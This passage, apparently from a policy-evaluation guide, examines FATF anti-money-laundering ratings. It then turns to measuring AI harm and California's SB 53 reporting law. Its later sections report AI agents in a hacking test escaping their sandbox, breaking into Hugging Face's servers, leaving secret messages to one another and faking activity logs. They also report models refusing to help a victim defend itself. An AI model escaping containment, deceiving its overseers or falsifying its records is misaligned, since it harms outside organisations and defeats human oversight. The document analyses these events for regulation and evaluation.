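- How far do the authorities pursue confiscation as a policy objective?
- How well do they confiscate criminal property, including the proceeds of foreign crimes and money that has left the country?
- Do border officials confiscate cash that travellers fail to declare, and does this deter others?
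- How well do the results fit the country's risks and priorities?

The country answers with statistics and case histories. The statistics might include how many cases led prosecutors to seek confiscation, how much they obtained, what share of seized property the courts later confiscated, and what share of confiscation orders the state collected. Those shares matter because a country can seize billions and keep very little, as the US tax investigators' figures showed. The case histories let assessors see whether the totals come from major criminals or from hundreds of small-time ones.

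No formula turns the answers into a grade. The assessors choose one of four:

- **High:** the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs minor improvements.
- **Substantial:** it achieves the outcome to a large extent and needs moderate improvements.
- **Moderate:** it achieves the outcome to some extent and needs major improvements.
- **Low:** it achieves the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all, and needs fundamental improvements.

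FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) shows how a country's grades for its laws and for their effectiveness can differ. The report rates Belgium largely compliant on both confiscation Recommendations, the second-best of the four grades for laws, but only moderately effective at confiscation. The assessors found a comprehensive legal framework, but the amounts confiscated didn't match Belgium's policies and priorities or its risks, which include drug trafficking, professional launderers and organised crime networks.

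According to the assessors, part of the problem was that Belgium had too few investigators and so chose laundering cases by how profitable they would be to open. That favoured cases with assets the state could take quickly and easily over complex ones. Such a policy could raise the amount confiscated per investigator while leaving the most capable networks alone, so an evaluator who measured only confiscations might have judged it a success.

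The country can comment on the assessors' draft and meet them in person, and independent reviewers also read it, but the assessors decide which grades to propose. The FATF's members then discuss the draft at a plenary meeting, where they can overrule a grade only by consensus. The assessed country has no vote. The consensus rule gives the assessors a good deal of protection from lobbying, because a government that wants a better grade has to persuade every other member.

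### What follows from poor grades

Every country has to report back on the problems found in its evaluation. Countries with better grades go into regular follow-up, while the others go into enhanced follow-up and report more often. Belgium went into enhanced follow-up and received a list of actions to complete within three years, including giving investigators more resources and better technology.

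The worst results can put a country before a review group that decides whether to name it publicly. FATF (2022) set out the thresholds in its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, a review of 120 evaluations since 2013. Any one of these results could bring a country up for review:

- a failing grade on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, where failing means partially compliant or non-compliant;
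- a failing grade on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover matters such as customer checks and making laundering a crime;
- a low or moderate grade on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two lows;
- a low grade on six or more outcomes.

Belgium would not have met these thresholds, despite its nine moderate grades, because it had no lows. Even a country with 11 moderate grades would have avoided review on effectiveness grounds. A weak country's government therefore has the most reason to argue with the assessors over whether a grade should be low or moderate.

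A country that the FATF names usually goes on the "grey list", officially called jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and agrees to an action plan. Bulgaria made its commitment in October 2023. In June 2026 the FATF (2026) judged that Bulgaria had substantially completed the plan and that assessors should visit to verify the reforms before Bulgaria leaves the list. By 2022 the FATF had publicly identified more than 80 countries, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes and left the process. These exits are good evidence that pressure gets governments to act, but not that laundering fell, since a country leaves by completing its action plan.

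### Good laws and weaker results

The 2022 review compared the two kinds of grade across the 120 countries. The first column below gives the share of technical grades that were compliant or largely compliant, and the second gives the share of effectiveness grades that were substantial or high.

| | Laws and powers | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85 percent | 43 percent |
| Countries that belong only to one of the FATF's regional partner bodies | 73 percent | 14 percent |
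| All 120 countries | 76 percent | 21 percent |

Criminals often use companies to hide money, but countries did worse than average on rules about who owns companies, both in having adequate laws and in being effective. Fifty-two percent of countries had adequate laws, and only 9 percent were substantially effective. Supervision was effective in 10 percent. The FATF concluded that many governments still take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and don't focus on results.

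However, the overall gap looks larger than it should because the FATF updated many of the technical grades after countries fixed their laws, but left the effectiveness grades unchanged. For example, 51 percent of countries had a good grade for Recommendation 1, which requires countries to assess their risks, in the original reports, and 75 percent did after follow-up. The matching effectiveness grade, for understanding risks and responding to them, was good in 83 percent of FATF members and 19 percent of the others, or about 34 percent of all 120 countries. The gap was therefore 17 percentage points in the original reports and 41 points after follow-up. Some of the countries that improved their laws probably became more effective too, but their effectiveness grades stayed the same.

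The FATF reports that technical compliance rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent, and credits its own evaluations for the rise. That is plausible, since governments have a strong interest in avoiding the grey list. But the 2012 figure comes from the end of an evaluation round that used the 2003 standards, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

### The 2022 methodology and the grades so far

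The FATF adopted a new methodology in 2022 and began using it in 2024, in its fifth round of evaluations. An FATF handout describes the main changes. Assessors pay more attention to each country's biggest risks, so a government gets less credit for easy convictions in low-risk areas. Their recommendations include specific actions and deadlines. The cycle lasts six years, down from an average of ten.

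The new methodology also grades financial firms and non-financial businesses separately. Under the old one, outcome 3 covered the supervision of both groups and outcome 4 covered their preventive steps, so the combined grade could partly hide poor supervision of a country's lawyers if its banks were well supervised.

The first two FATF reports of the new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, came out in December 2025. Reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore followed in April and May 2026, and those on Canada and Türkiye in September. The FATF's table also includes Latvia and Serbia, which the Council of Europe's regional body assessed. The figures for Türkiye come from *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review* in Hürriyet Daily News.

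| | Good technical grades (of 40) | High | Substantial | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 33 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Austria | 39 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Italy | 36 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Singapore | 38 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Türkiye | 38 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Latvia | 39 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Serbia | 36 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Malaysia has good grades for all its laws but only moderate grades for prosecuting launderers and confiscating criminal money. Serbia's confiscation law is only partially compliant, but its effectiveness grade for confiscation is substantial. Austria and Latvia each have 39 good technical grades, but Latvia has ten good effectiveness grades and Austria has three. Ranking these countries by their laws alone would be a poor guide to their effectiveness.

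Grading financial and non-financial firms separately has already proved useful. Five of the seven countries in the FATF's table had a substantial grade for the financial sector but a moderate one for non-financial businesses. Singapore did well on both, and Belgium on neither. In Belgium, assessors found that supervisors of non-financial businesses made few inspections, even though many of the businesses they inspected were breaking the rules.

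Complex laundering cases are a common weakness. Four of the seven countries received a moderate grade for investigating and prosecuting laundering. The FATF told Singapore to pursue more complex, high-value investigations, according to Mothership's news report *S'pore improves on processes to counter financial crime since last review* (2026). paNOW's *Canada can do more to prosecute sophisticated money laundering cases* (2026) reports that Canada, which assessors visited in November 2025, was making progress against laundering but could also do more about complex cases.

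Comparing a country with its own past is harder. FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) gave the country four substantial grades and seven moderate ones. Ten years later it had two substantial and nine moderate, after its grades for understanding risk and for international cooperation fell. Belgium may have become less effective in those areas, or its risks may have grown faster than its response. But the test had also changed. The FATF had introduced a new methodology and new standards on recovering criminal assets. FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) describes the new standards as the first significant changes to its confiscation rules in more than three decades. The FATF amended the methodology again in June 2026, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. Singapore's move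 from enhanced to regular follow-up is easier to interpret, because it happened while the standards were getting tougher.

### Whether the grades measure results

Ronald Pol, whose estimate of a 0.1 percent recovery rate appeared earlier, argued in a 2018 article, *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, that most of the FATF's "outcomes" are really outputs. The list supports him, since only outcomes 5, 10 and 11 describe preventing harm. The rest describe what officials and firms do, such as supervising, reporting, prosecuting and confiscating. None measures whether criminals launder less money or commit fewer crimes. The methodology also has an overall objective of protecting the financial system from laundering and terrorist financing, but the FATF doesn't grade countries on it.

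Even the ratings for prevention depend on evidence about what countries do. Singapore was rated moderate on outcomes 10 (terrorist financing) and 11 (weapons financing). To improve on terrorist financing, it needs to streamline how it notifies the relevant authorities and firms, and to freeze suspects' funds as well as detain the suspects. To improve on weapons financing, it needs broader and more intensive supervision of cryptocurrency firms and the companies that set up other companies. These steps are sensible, but a country could take all of them without anyone knowing whether terrorists or weapons smugglers had found it harder to move money.

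The grade definitions are also misleading. Latvia has a high grade for confiscation, which should mean that it confiscates the proceeds of crime "to a very large extent". Published estimates suggest that governments recover only about 0.1 to 2 percent of criminal money. Latvia may do better, but it is very unlikely to recover most of its criminals' income. Assessors must be grading countries on what they can reasonably be expected to achieve. A high grade then means that the authorities are good at confiscation, but criminals may still keep nearly all of their proceeds.

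One case can also support opposite conclusions. In 2023 Singapore arrested ten foreigners, who were later convicted, in a case involving S$3 billion in assets. Mothership quotes the FATF's view that the case "highlights the quality of Singapore's law enforcement". The case does reflect well on the police, but the offenders had first brought billions from illegal gambling into the country, so it is also evidence that the earlier checks failed. Singapore received substantial grades for both confiscation and the supervision of banks. An evaluator would also want to know how many similar groups the police hadn't caught, which can't be determined from successful prosecutions.

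Levi, Reuter and Halliday also found that the country reports make little serious use of data, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to demand proof. Without figures, a reader can't tell how much worse Belgium's confiscation results would have had to be for it to get a low grade, or whether another team would have set the same threshold. Nor can a reader tell from the grades alone whether Latvia got five high grades because its system is unusually good or because its assessors were more generous than Austria's.

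More data would help only if countries reported it honestly, and they have reasons not to. Assessors get most of their statistics from the government they are grading, and bad numbers may put the country on the grey list. *Strategies to avoid blacklisting* (2019), by Ferwerda, Ioana Deleanu and Brigitte Unger, is about how countries present their laundering statistics to avoid being listed.

A government can improve its figures without inventing anything. If police seize €100 million and the courts later confiscate €20 million, the government can put the first number in its summary and the second in an annex. It can count every report a bank files as a success, though a bank that fears a fine may report almost anything. It can also prosecute many small launderers, which raises the conviction count faster than one difficult case against a professional. Assessors can catch some of this by asking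 every country for the same few figures, with fixed definitions, and checking a sample against court records.

Countries can also time their risk assessments to prepare for an evaluation. For its 2022 review, the FATF examined 59 evaluations. Nearly two-thirds of the countries had completed a risk assessment in the year before the assessors visited, and about a third of those had finished it in the last six months. For more than half the countries, it was their first. Some governments had probably left a required job until the last minute, while others may have had good reasons to update an old document. The FATF found that many hadn't had time to act on their findings. The evaluation prompted them to write the assessments, but the visit came too early to show whether the assessments were useful.

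### What the ratings are good for

The effectiveness grades are still a big improvement on checking laws alone. Malaysia would have looked almost flawless under the old approach, but now its government has to explain why such good laws lead to only moderate results in prosecution and confiscation.

The burden of proof also gives governments a reason to keep records. When Ferwerda's team asked EU countries for AML figures, most couldn't supply them and faced no consequences. In Belgium's evaluation, by contrast, the assessors criticised the lack of complete figures on legal cooperation with other countries, particularly from prosecutors' offices outside Brussels, and said that Belgium therefore couldn't demonstrate that it cooperated whenever it should. Belgium was still rated largely compliant on the Recommendation that deals with statistics, so even the rule about keeping statistics is easier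 to satisfy formally than in practice.

Because the burden of proof is on the country, Belgium's moderate grade could mean either that its prosecutors cooperated badly or that they cooperated well but kept poor records. Ratings would be more informative if assessors distinguished the weaknesses they found from the strengths the country failed to prove.

Assessors can also grade a country without knowing how much money is laundered there, by comparing what its authorities do with the threats they say they face. If a country's own risk assessment lists cocaine trafficking as a major threat, but its prosecutors haven't brought a laundering case against traffickers in five years, something is wrong whether criminals launder €1 billion a year or €20 billion. This kind of comparison is useful wherever harm is hard to count, including in AI safety.

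That comparison is much better at finding failure than at confirming success, so the FATF's criticisms deserve more trust than its praise. A country that never prosecutes complex cases can't be deterring professional launderers through prosecution, so a low grade is strong evidence of failure in that part of the system. A high grade shows that the authorities are active and competent, but launderers may have adapted to them or moved to a sector with weaker supervision.

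The FATF could test its high grades against evidence from outside the evaluations, such as the fees that professional launderers charge. Investigators sometimes learn these fees from informants, intercepted messages and court cases. If launderers charged no more in countries with high grades than in similar countries with low ones, the grades would probably measure little beyond how well a government runs its AML system.

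## Defining the harm and how a rule should reduce it

An evaluator judging whether an AI law reduces harm first has to decide which harm to count. "Harm from AI" is too vague, because two careful people using it would reach very different totals. A usable definition specifies who suffers, how badly, over what period, and what part an AI system played.

A definition of harm also needs a unit of measurement. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, quotes a press report of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their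 own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and got into at least two other parties' systems.

The same event could count as one intrusion, three victims, 41 servers or 17,600 actions. Victims are usually the best unit, since the law exists to protect them. A count of actions would rise if the next agent needed more attempts to do the same damage.

### Four harms, defined well enough to count

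These definitions are invented, but an evaluator could use any of them.

| Harm | Who suffers | How badly | The AI system's part | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | An organisation other than the developer | Someone else's code runs on its live systems without permission | An agent did it, and no person chose the target | Each quarter |
| Fraud | A resident of the state | Loses more than $500 | The fraudster used a cloned voice or AI-written messages | Each year |
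| Harm to chatbot users | A user under 18 | Needs hospital treatment for self-harm, or dies | A chatbot had encouraged it in the previous 30 days | Each year |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Members of the public | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one event | A model gave expert-level help with the weapon | Ten years |

The definition of cyber intrusion leaves out attacks that people direct. At a hearing in August, an Anthropic manager told legislators that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model against 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work (CalMatters, transcript of the *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). An evaluator who cares about such campaigns should count them separately, because they need different safeguards. For example, a filter on customers' requests would not stop an intrusion by an agent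 that its own developer is testing with the filters off.

Fraud is easy to measure in money, but victims rarely know whether software produced the voice on the phone. The evaluator can count every fraud of one kind, such as calls from a supposed relative in trouble, and have investigators check a random sample for the use of AI. If there are 4,000 such frauds and the investigators find AI in 30 out of 200, the estimate is 600 frauds involving AI.

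It is harder to establish cause when the harm is to chatbot users. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announces a suit accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to children, among others, while concealing serious risks. The definition of harm has to depend on what the chatbot wrote, because publicity about one lawsuit encourages others, and some young users would have come to harm without the chatbot. An evaluator therefore needs access to conversations that only the company and the family may hold.

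The mass-casualty definition uses the threshold from California's law. It is precise, but it excludes an attack that kills 45 people. The number of qualifying events over ten years will probably be zero with or without the law, so an evaluator also needs evidence from events that stopped short of disaster.

### Broad and narrow definitions

A narrow definition produces a short list of events that everyone agrees are serious, but the list may be too short to show whether anything has changed. If independent events average 10 a year, chance alone will typically move the yearly count by about 3, the square root of 10. A law that prevented a fifth of them would reduce the count by 2, too few to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 events a year, the same law would prevent 200, while chance would typically move the count by about 32.

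A broad definition of harm makes change easier to detect, but a fall in minor harms can hide a rise in serious ones. Suppose a state records 990 nuisances and 10 serious intrusions in one year, then 792 nuisances and 20 serious intrusions the next. The total has fallen by 19 percent, although serious intrusions have doubled. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using a broad definition, sorting events by severity and publishing a separate count for each level.

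A definition can also include dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property, a hazard arises when an attribute moves outside its safe range, and harm is what people then suffer. In the Hugging Face case, the isolation of the test environment was an attribute. The hazard arose when agents reached the internet, which OpenAI had forbidden, and the break-in was the harm. Counting hazards gives earlier warning, but some would never have led to harm, so hazards too need their own column.

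Evaluators are unlikely to find ready-made measures of harm. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers on AI ethics and found that most examined the model or its output, often with no link to where people experience harm and no guidance on what level should prompt a change. Nearly half concerned fairness, and the database search stopped in August 2023, so the review is a poor guide to measures for today's AI agents. But it shows how easily researchers end up measuring the model because that is what they have available.

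### From the rule to the harm

With the harm defined, the evaluator writes down each step by which the rule should reduce it. For a law that requires a safeguard, there are four. The law has to cover the risky activity, the covered firms have to comply, the safeguard has to work, and the harm it stops must not reappear elsewhere. Multiplying the four shares gives the reduction in total harm:

reduction = coverage × compliance × effectiveness × share not displaced

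Suppose a law covers 80 percent of the risky activity and 70 percent of covered firms comply. The safeguard stops half of the harm where firms use it, and 60 percent of that reduction lasts, while the rest is lost to displacement. Then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168

Total harm falls by 16.8 percent. If there would otherwise have been 1,000 intrusions a year, the law prevents 168. None of the four figures is terrible, but the total reduction is smaller than any of them because they are multiplied together.

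The next table shows what happens if the regulator improves one link and leaves the others alone.

| Link | Starting value | Reduction in harm if the link gains 10 points | Reduction in harm if the link is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80 percent | 18.9 percent | 21 percent |
| Compliance | 70 percent | 19.2 percent | 24 percent |
| Effectiveness of the safeguard | 50 percent | 20.2 percent | 33.6 percent |
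| Share not displaced | 60 percent | 19.6 percent | 28 percent |

Even with perfect compliance, the law would reduce the harm by only 24 percent. The safeguard is the weakest factor, and making it fully effective would double the law's effect. But improving compliance is still the better use of money for now if ten more points of compliance require only a few extra inspections, while ten more points of effectiveness require years of research.

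For a disclosure law such as SB 53, the calculation needs a fifth factor, because a developer can comply without having the safeguard. This factor is the share of complying developers that promise the safeguard in their published frameworks. If only half do, the 16.8 percent falls to 8.4 percent.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The calculation assumes that nobody would have used the safeguard without the law. In the example of 1,000 intrusions, suppose half of the covered firms would have installed it anyway. Voluntary action would have cut the number of intrusions to 880. With the law, the number falls to 832, so the law prevents 48 intrusions, or about 5 percent.

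Compliance should also be measured as a share of risky activity, although regulators usually report it as a share of firms. If seven out of ten firms comply but the other three account for half of the risk, the compliance rate is 50 percent, and the reduction is 12 percent. Severity matters in a similar way, because a safeguard that stops half of all intrusions may stop the half that would have done the least damage.

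Improving one link can also weaken another. For example, a stricter filter may drive more people to other models. If effectiveness rose from 50 to 80 percent but the share not displaced fell from 60 to 30 percent, the reduction in harm would drop to 13.4 percent even though the safeguard had improved.

Safeguards can cause harm too, and the formula has no term for this harm. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to defend itself. Leading American models kept refusing to help because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one.

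Finally, the inputs are guesses, and errors in them multiply. If coverage could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, compliance from 60 to 80, effectiveness from 30 to 70 and the share not displaced from 40 to 80, the reduction could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. Neither extreme is likely, since all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. But an evaluator who publishes "16.8 percent" without the range greatly overstates how precisely the reduction is known. The calculation is more useful for finding which factor most limits the reduction than for estimating its size.

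### The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Sabin's account of the company's technical report, by late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

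The evaluation measured how well the models could hack, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI publicly made that connection on 21 July.

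OpenAI's later report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". There was at least one other early signal. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company hadn't disclosed the hijacking.

### Why the state said no report was due

The breach did not cause the injuries or mass damage that most of SB 53's reporting categories require, so a report was due only if the breach fell into the category for models that deceive their developers.

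Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the event against that category's wording. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and arguably in a test that wasn't designed to provoke deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the event had to show materially increased catastrophic risk, since the attack injured nobody and cost little money. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so whether the event qualified under their laws would have been just as uncertain.

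SB 53's exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was about hacking. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The evidence of deception also grew after Arnold and Llerena wrote their commentary in July. According to Mission Local, the evaluator METR reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If so, the case depends mainly on the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to interpret before anyone else knows what happened. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't require the developer to know how serious an event was before reporting it, because reporting is supposed to produce that information.

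The state had taken its position before METR's findings came out. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the event "did not meet the threshold". In the same exchange, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, listed the thresholds for deaths and financial damage, but neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. Snow acknowledged that the state knew about the incidents only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and said his office was still evaluating the thresholds.

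A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. The governor's office added that the law was designed to be updated. There is a good argument for a threshold, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one. But the Hugging Face breach wasn't a routine cybersecurity incident. Snow himself told legislators that it was different because no human had directed it. A rule limited to agents that enter an outside organisation's live systems without human direction would probably produce few reports.

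### Similar cases at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs, and it found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's witness at the August hearing said the models had acted as though they were still in the exercise, and that the incident had affected no customer data. The company stopped its tests and notified the organisations. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these events.

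Anthropic's cases show the problem with relying on deception to identify loss of control. A model that mistakes a real company for part of a test isn't trying to deceive anyone, but the company has still suffered an intrusion. These cases would meet the definition of cyber intrusion in the table above if the models had run code on live systems, regardless of why they did so.

There may be many more events like these. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control. The events may range from ones as serious as the attack on Hugging Face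 to ones that lasted seconds and affected nobody.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the claims yet. The suit could force changes at OpenAI, but it came four months after the harm.

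### Whether a broader law would have caught it

Senate Bill 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach because it could be triggered in several ways. Wiener had a stake in the matter, since he wrote both bills and was running for Congress, though he had told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that audits and a duty to take further precautions could have helped prevent such incidents.

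Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the most expensive and large-scale models could give the public a false sense of security. That objection is weak here because the agents ran on a leading developer's most advanced models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies mainly to the largest models.

Even if SB 1047 had required a report of the breach, it might not have prevented it. The shutdown requirement alone would probably have made little difference, because staff considered stopping the evaluation on 27 June but let it run. An auditor might have done more by finding out beforehand how staff responded to alerts, but only if the audit covered internal tests.

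The clearest failure in the chain was in the safeguard, specifically in what people did after the monitoring tool had worked. Peter Wallich, a policy expert quoted by Kahn and Forlini, says most AI regulation doesn't cover models that companies use internally. SB 53 covers them in part, since its frameworks and confidential summaries must address internal use. Compliance is in dispute. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Displacement hardly applies, because there was no human attacker to go elsewhere.

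A duty to report hazards could have created a second chance to prevent the breach. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days of seeing it, the state would have learned of the late-May sightings by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. The Office of Emergency Services had no power to stop the tests, so the report would have prevented the breach only if it had led OpenAI to act on a warning its own staff had already seen.

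## Counting harm when many incidents go unreported

If California had required OpenAI to report every loss of control, the state's incident count for 2026 could have risen by more than 80, based on the figure in the attorney general's complaint. This increase could have occurred without any change in the agents' behavior, because more incidents would have been reported.

A raw count of reports can't show whether harm rose or fell, because the count depends on exposure, the incident rate, and the reporting rate. Exposure is the amount of activity that could cause harm, such as hours of agent use. The incident rate is how often that activity goes wrong. The reporting rate is the share of incidents that reach the body counting them.

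reports = exposure × incident rate × reporting rate

Suppose AI agents work 10 million hours in a year and cause 20 incidents per million hours, or 200 in all. If companies report a fifth of those to the state, it receives 40 reports. A reporting law then takes effect, and the state receives 60 reports the following year. Agents may have become more dangerous, people may have used them more, or companies may have reported a larger share of incidents. Because the law is meant to increase reporting, the official figures will tend to look worse if it works.

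### Estimating the total from two lists

An evaluator can estimate the reporting rate by checking what share of the incidents on a separately compiled list, such as one based on victims' complaints, also appear on the official list. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

Say that before the law the official list has 40 incidents, an independent list has 30, and 6 appear on both. The state therefore knew about 6 of the 30 incidents that somebody else found, or 20 percent. If it also knew about 20 percent of all the others, its 40 reports came from a total of about 200. The general formula is

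estimated incidents = official reports × incidents on the independent list ÷ incidents on both

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Official reports | 40 | 60 |
| Incidents on the independent list | 30 | 50 |
| Incidents on both lists | 6 | 20 |
| Estimated incidents | 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200 | 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150 |
| Official reporting rate | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Exposure (agent hours) | 10 million | 20 million |
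| Incidents per million hours | 20 | 7.5 |

Reports rose by half, while estimated incidents fell by a quarter. Hours of use doubled, so the incident rate fell by 62.5 percent. At the old rate, 20 million hours of use would have produced 400 incidents.

These estimates are less certain than they look, because chance alone would typically move an overlap of 6 by about 2. If 8 incidents had matched, the first estimate would have been 150, and the estimated number of incidents would not have fallen. The estimated rate would still have fallen by 50 percent. The method doesn't work for very rare events, since both lists may be empty.

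The formula also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. With AI incidents this is usually false. A news story that puts an incident on the independent list may also push the company to file an official report. Dramatic incidents therefore tend to end up on both lists, while obscure ones are missing from both.

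The resulting error can be large. Suppose there are 200 incidents, of which 40 attract attention and 160 don't. The state hears about 30 of the conspicuous ones and journalists cover 20, so about 15 are on both lists. The state and the journalists each find 10 of the obscure ones, with perhaps one in common. The lists then contain 40 and 30 incidents, with 16 on both, and the formula gives a total of 75, which is 125 too low.

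If the estimate were off by the same proportion each year, the percentage change would still be right. But a new law can change the error. If journalists begin to find their stories through the official reports, the overlap grows and harm appears to fall. In the worked example, the overlap rose from 6 to 20, so an evaluator would have to rule out this explanation before concluding that the year was safer.

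Mismatched definitions push the estimate upward instead. If 10 of the 30 incidents on the first independent list were too minor for the law to cover, they could never have matched an official report. Excluding them lowers the estimate to 40 × 20 ÷ 6, or about 133, which would mean that incidents rose after the law.

Outsiders won't be able to do any of this with California's data, because the state's yearly summary won't identify individual incidents. The Office of Emergency Services would have to do the matching itself.

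### What the AI sources count

The number of reports California has received under SB 53 does not appear to have been published. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no yearly summaries filed under *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the first isn't due until January. Members of the public can also report incidents under the law, and a list of their reports could serve as the second source. Unfortunately, the Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to review them.

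The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find events in the news. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, and draws partly on the misuse reports that AI developers publish about their own customers.

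| Source | Who reports | What it misses | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Frontier developers, and the public if they wish | Events below the legal threshold, which the state says included the Hugging Face breach | None published |
| EU AI Office | Providers of the most advanced models | Incidents involving other models | No public total known |
| AI Incident Database | People who submit press stories and official documents | Anything that got no publicity | 1,597 records on 27 July 2026 |
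| OECD | Software that scans the news | Anything that got no publicity | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Developers, security firms, governments and journalists | Attacks nobody wrote about, and every other kind of harm | 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 |
| Police | Victims | Crimes that victims don't report or don't connect with AI | No systematic count known |
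| Insurers | Customers who make a claim | Uninsured and small losses | No systematic count known |

The two blanks at the bottom are a serious gap, since police and insurers are the sources closest to victims. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, concludes that scams, blackmail and similar crimes using AI are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

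Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. These totals depend heavily on when each year was counted, because incidents keep being added late. In September 2026 the database added a Kansas police officer's misuse of licence-plate cameras, which a local television station had covered in 2022, and a 2024 knife attack in Zürich, as the attacker came to trial. Atherton (2025) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that some of the roughly 100 incidents logged from August to October 2025 had surfaced late or waited to be processed.

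Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that totals for past years change. An evaluator should save dated copies of the database and compare yearly totals after the same delay, such as the 2025 total as of March 2026 with the 2026 total as of March 2027.

The OECD's total is about 12 times larger, mainly because its monitor defines an event much more loosely. The hazards it lists include Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, a talk in which the Greek prime minister told students about deepfakes, and Norway's limits on new data centres. The total rose by about 630 in three weeks, from 18,935 in mid-November. A new AI law could raise it further, because legislators would talk about AI's dangers in the debate and the software would log some of their speeches as hazards. One November entry that the software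 labelled an incident is mainly about Australia's decision to create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June.

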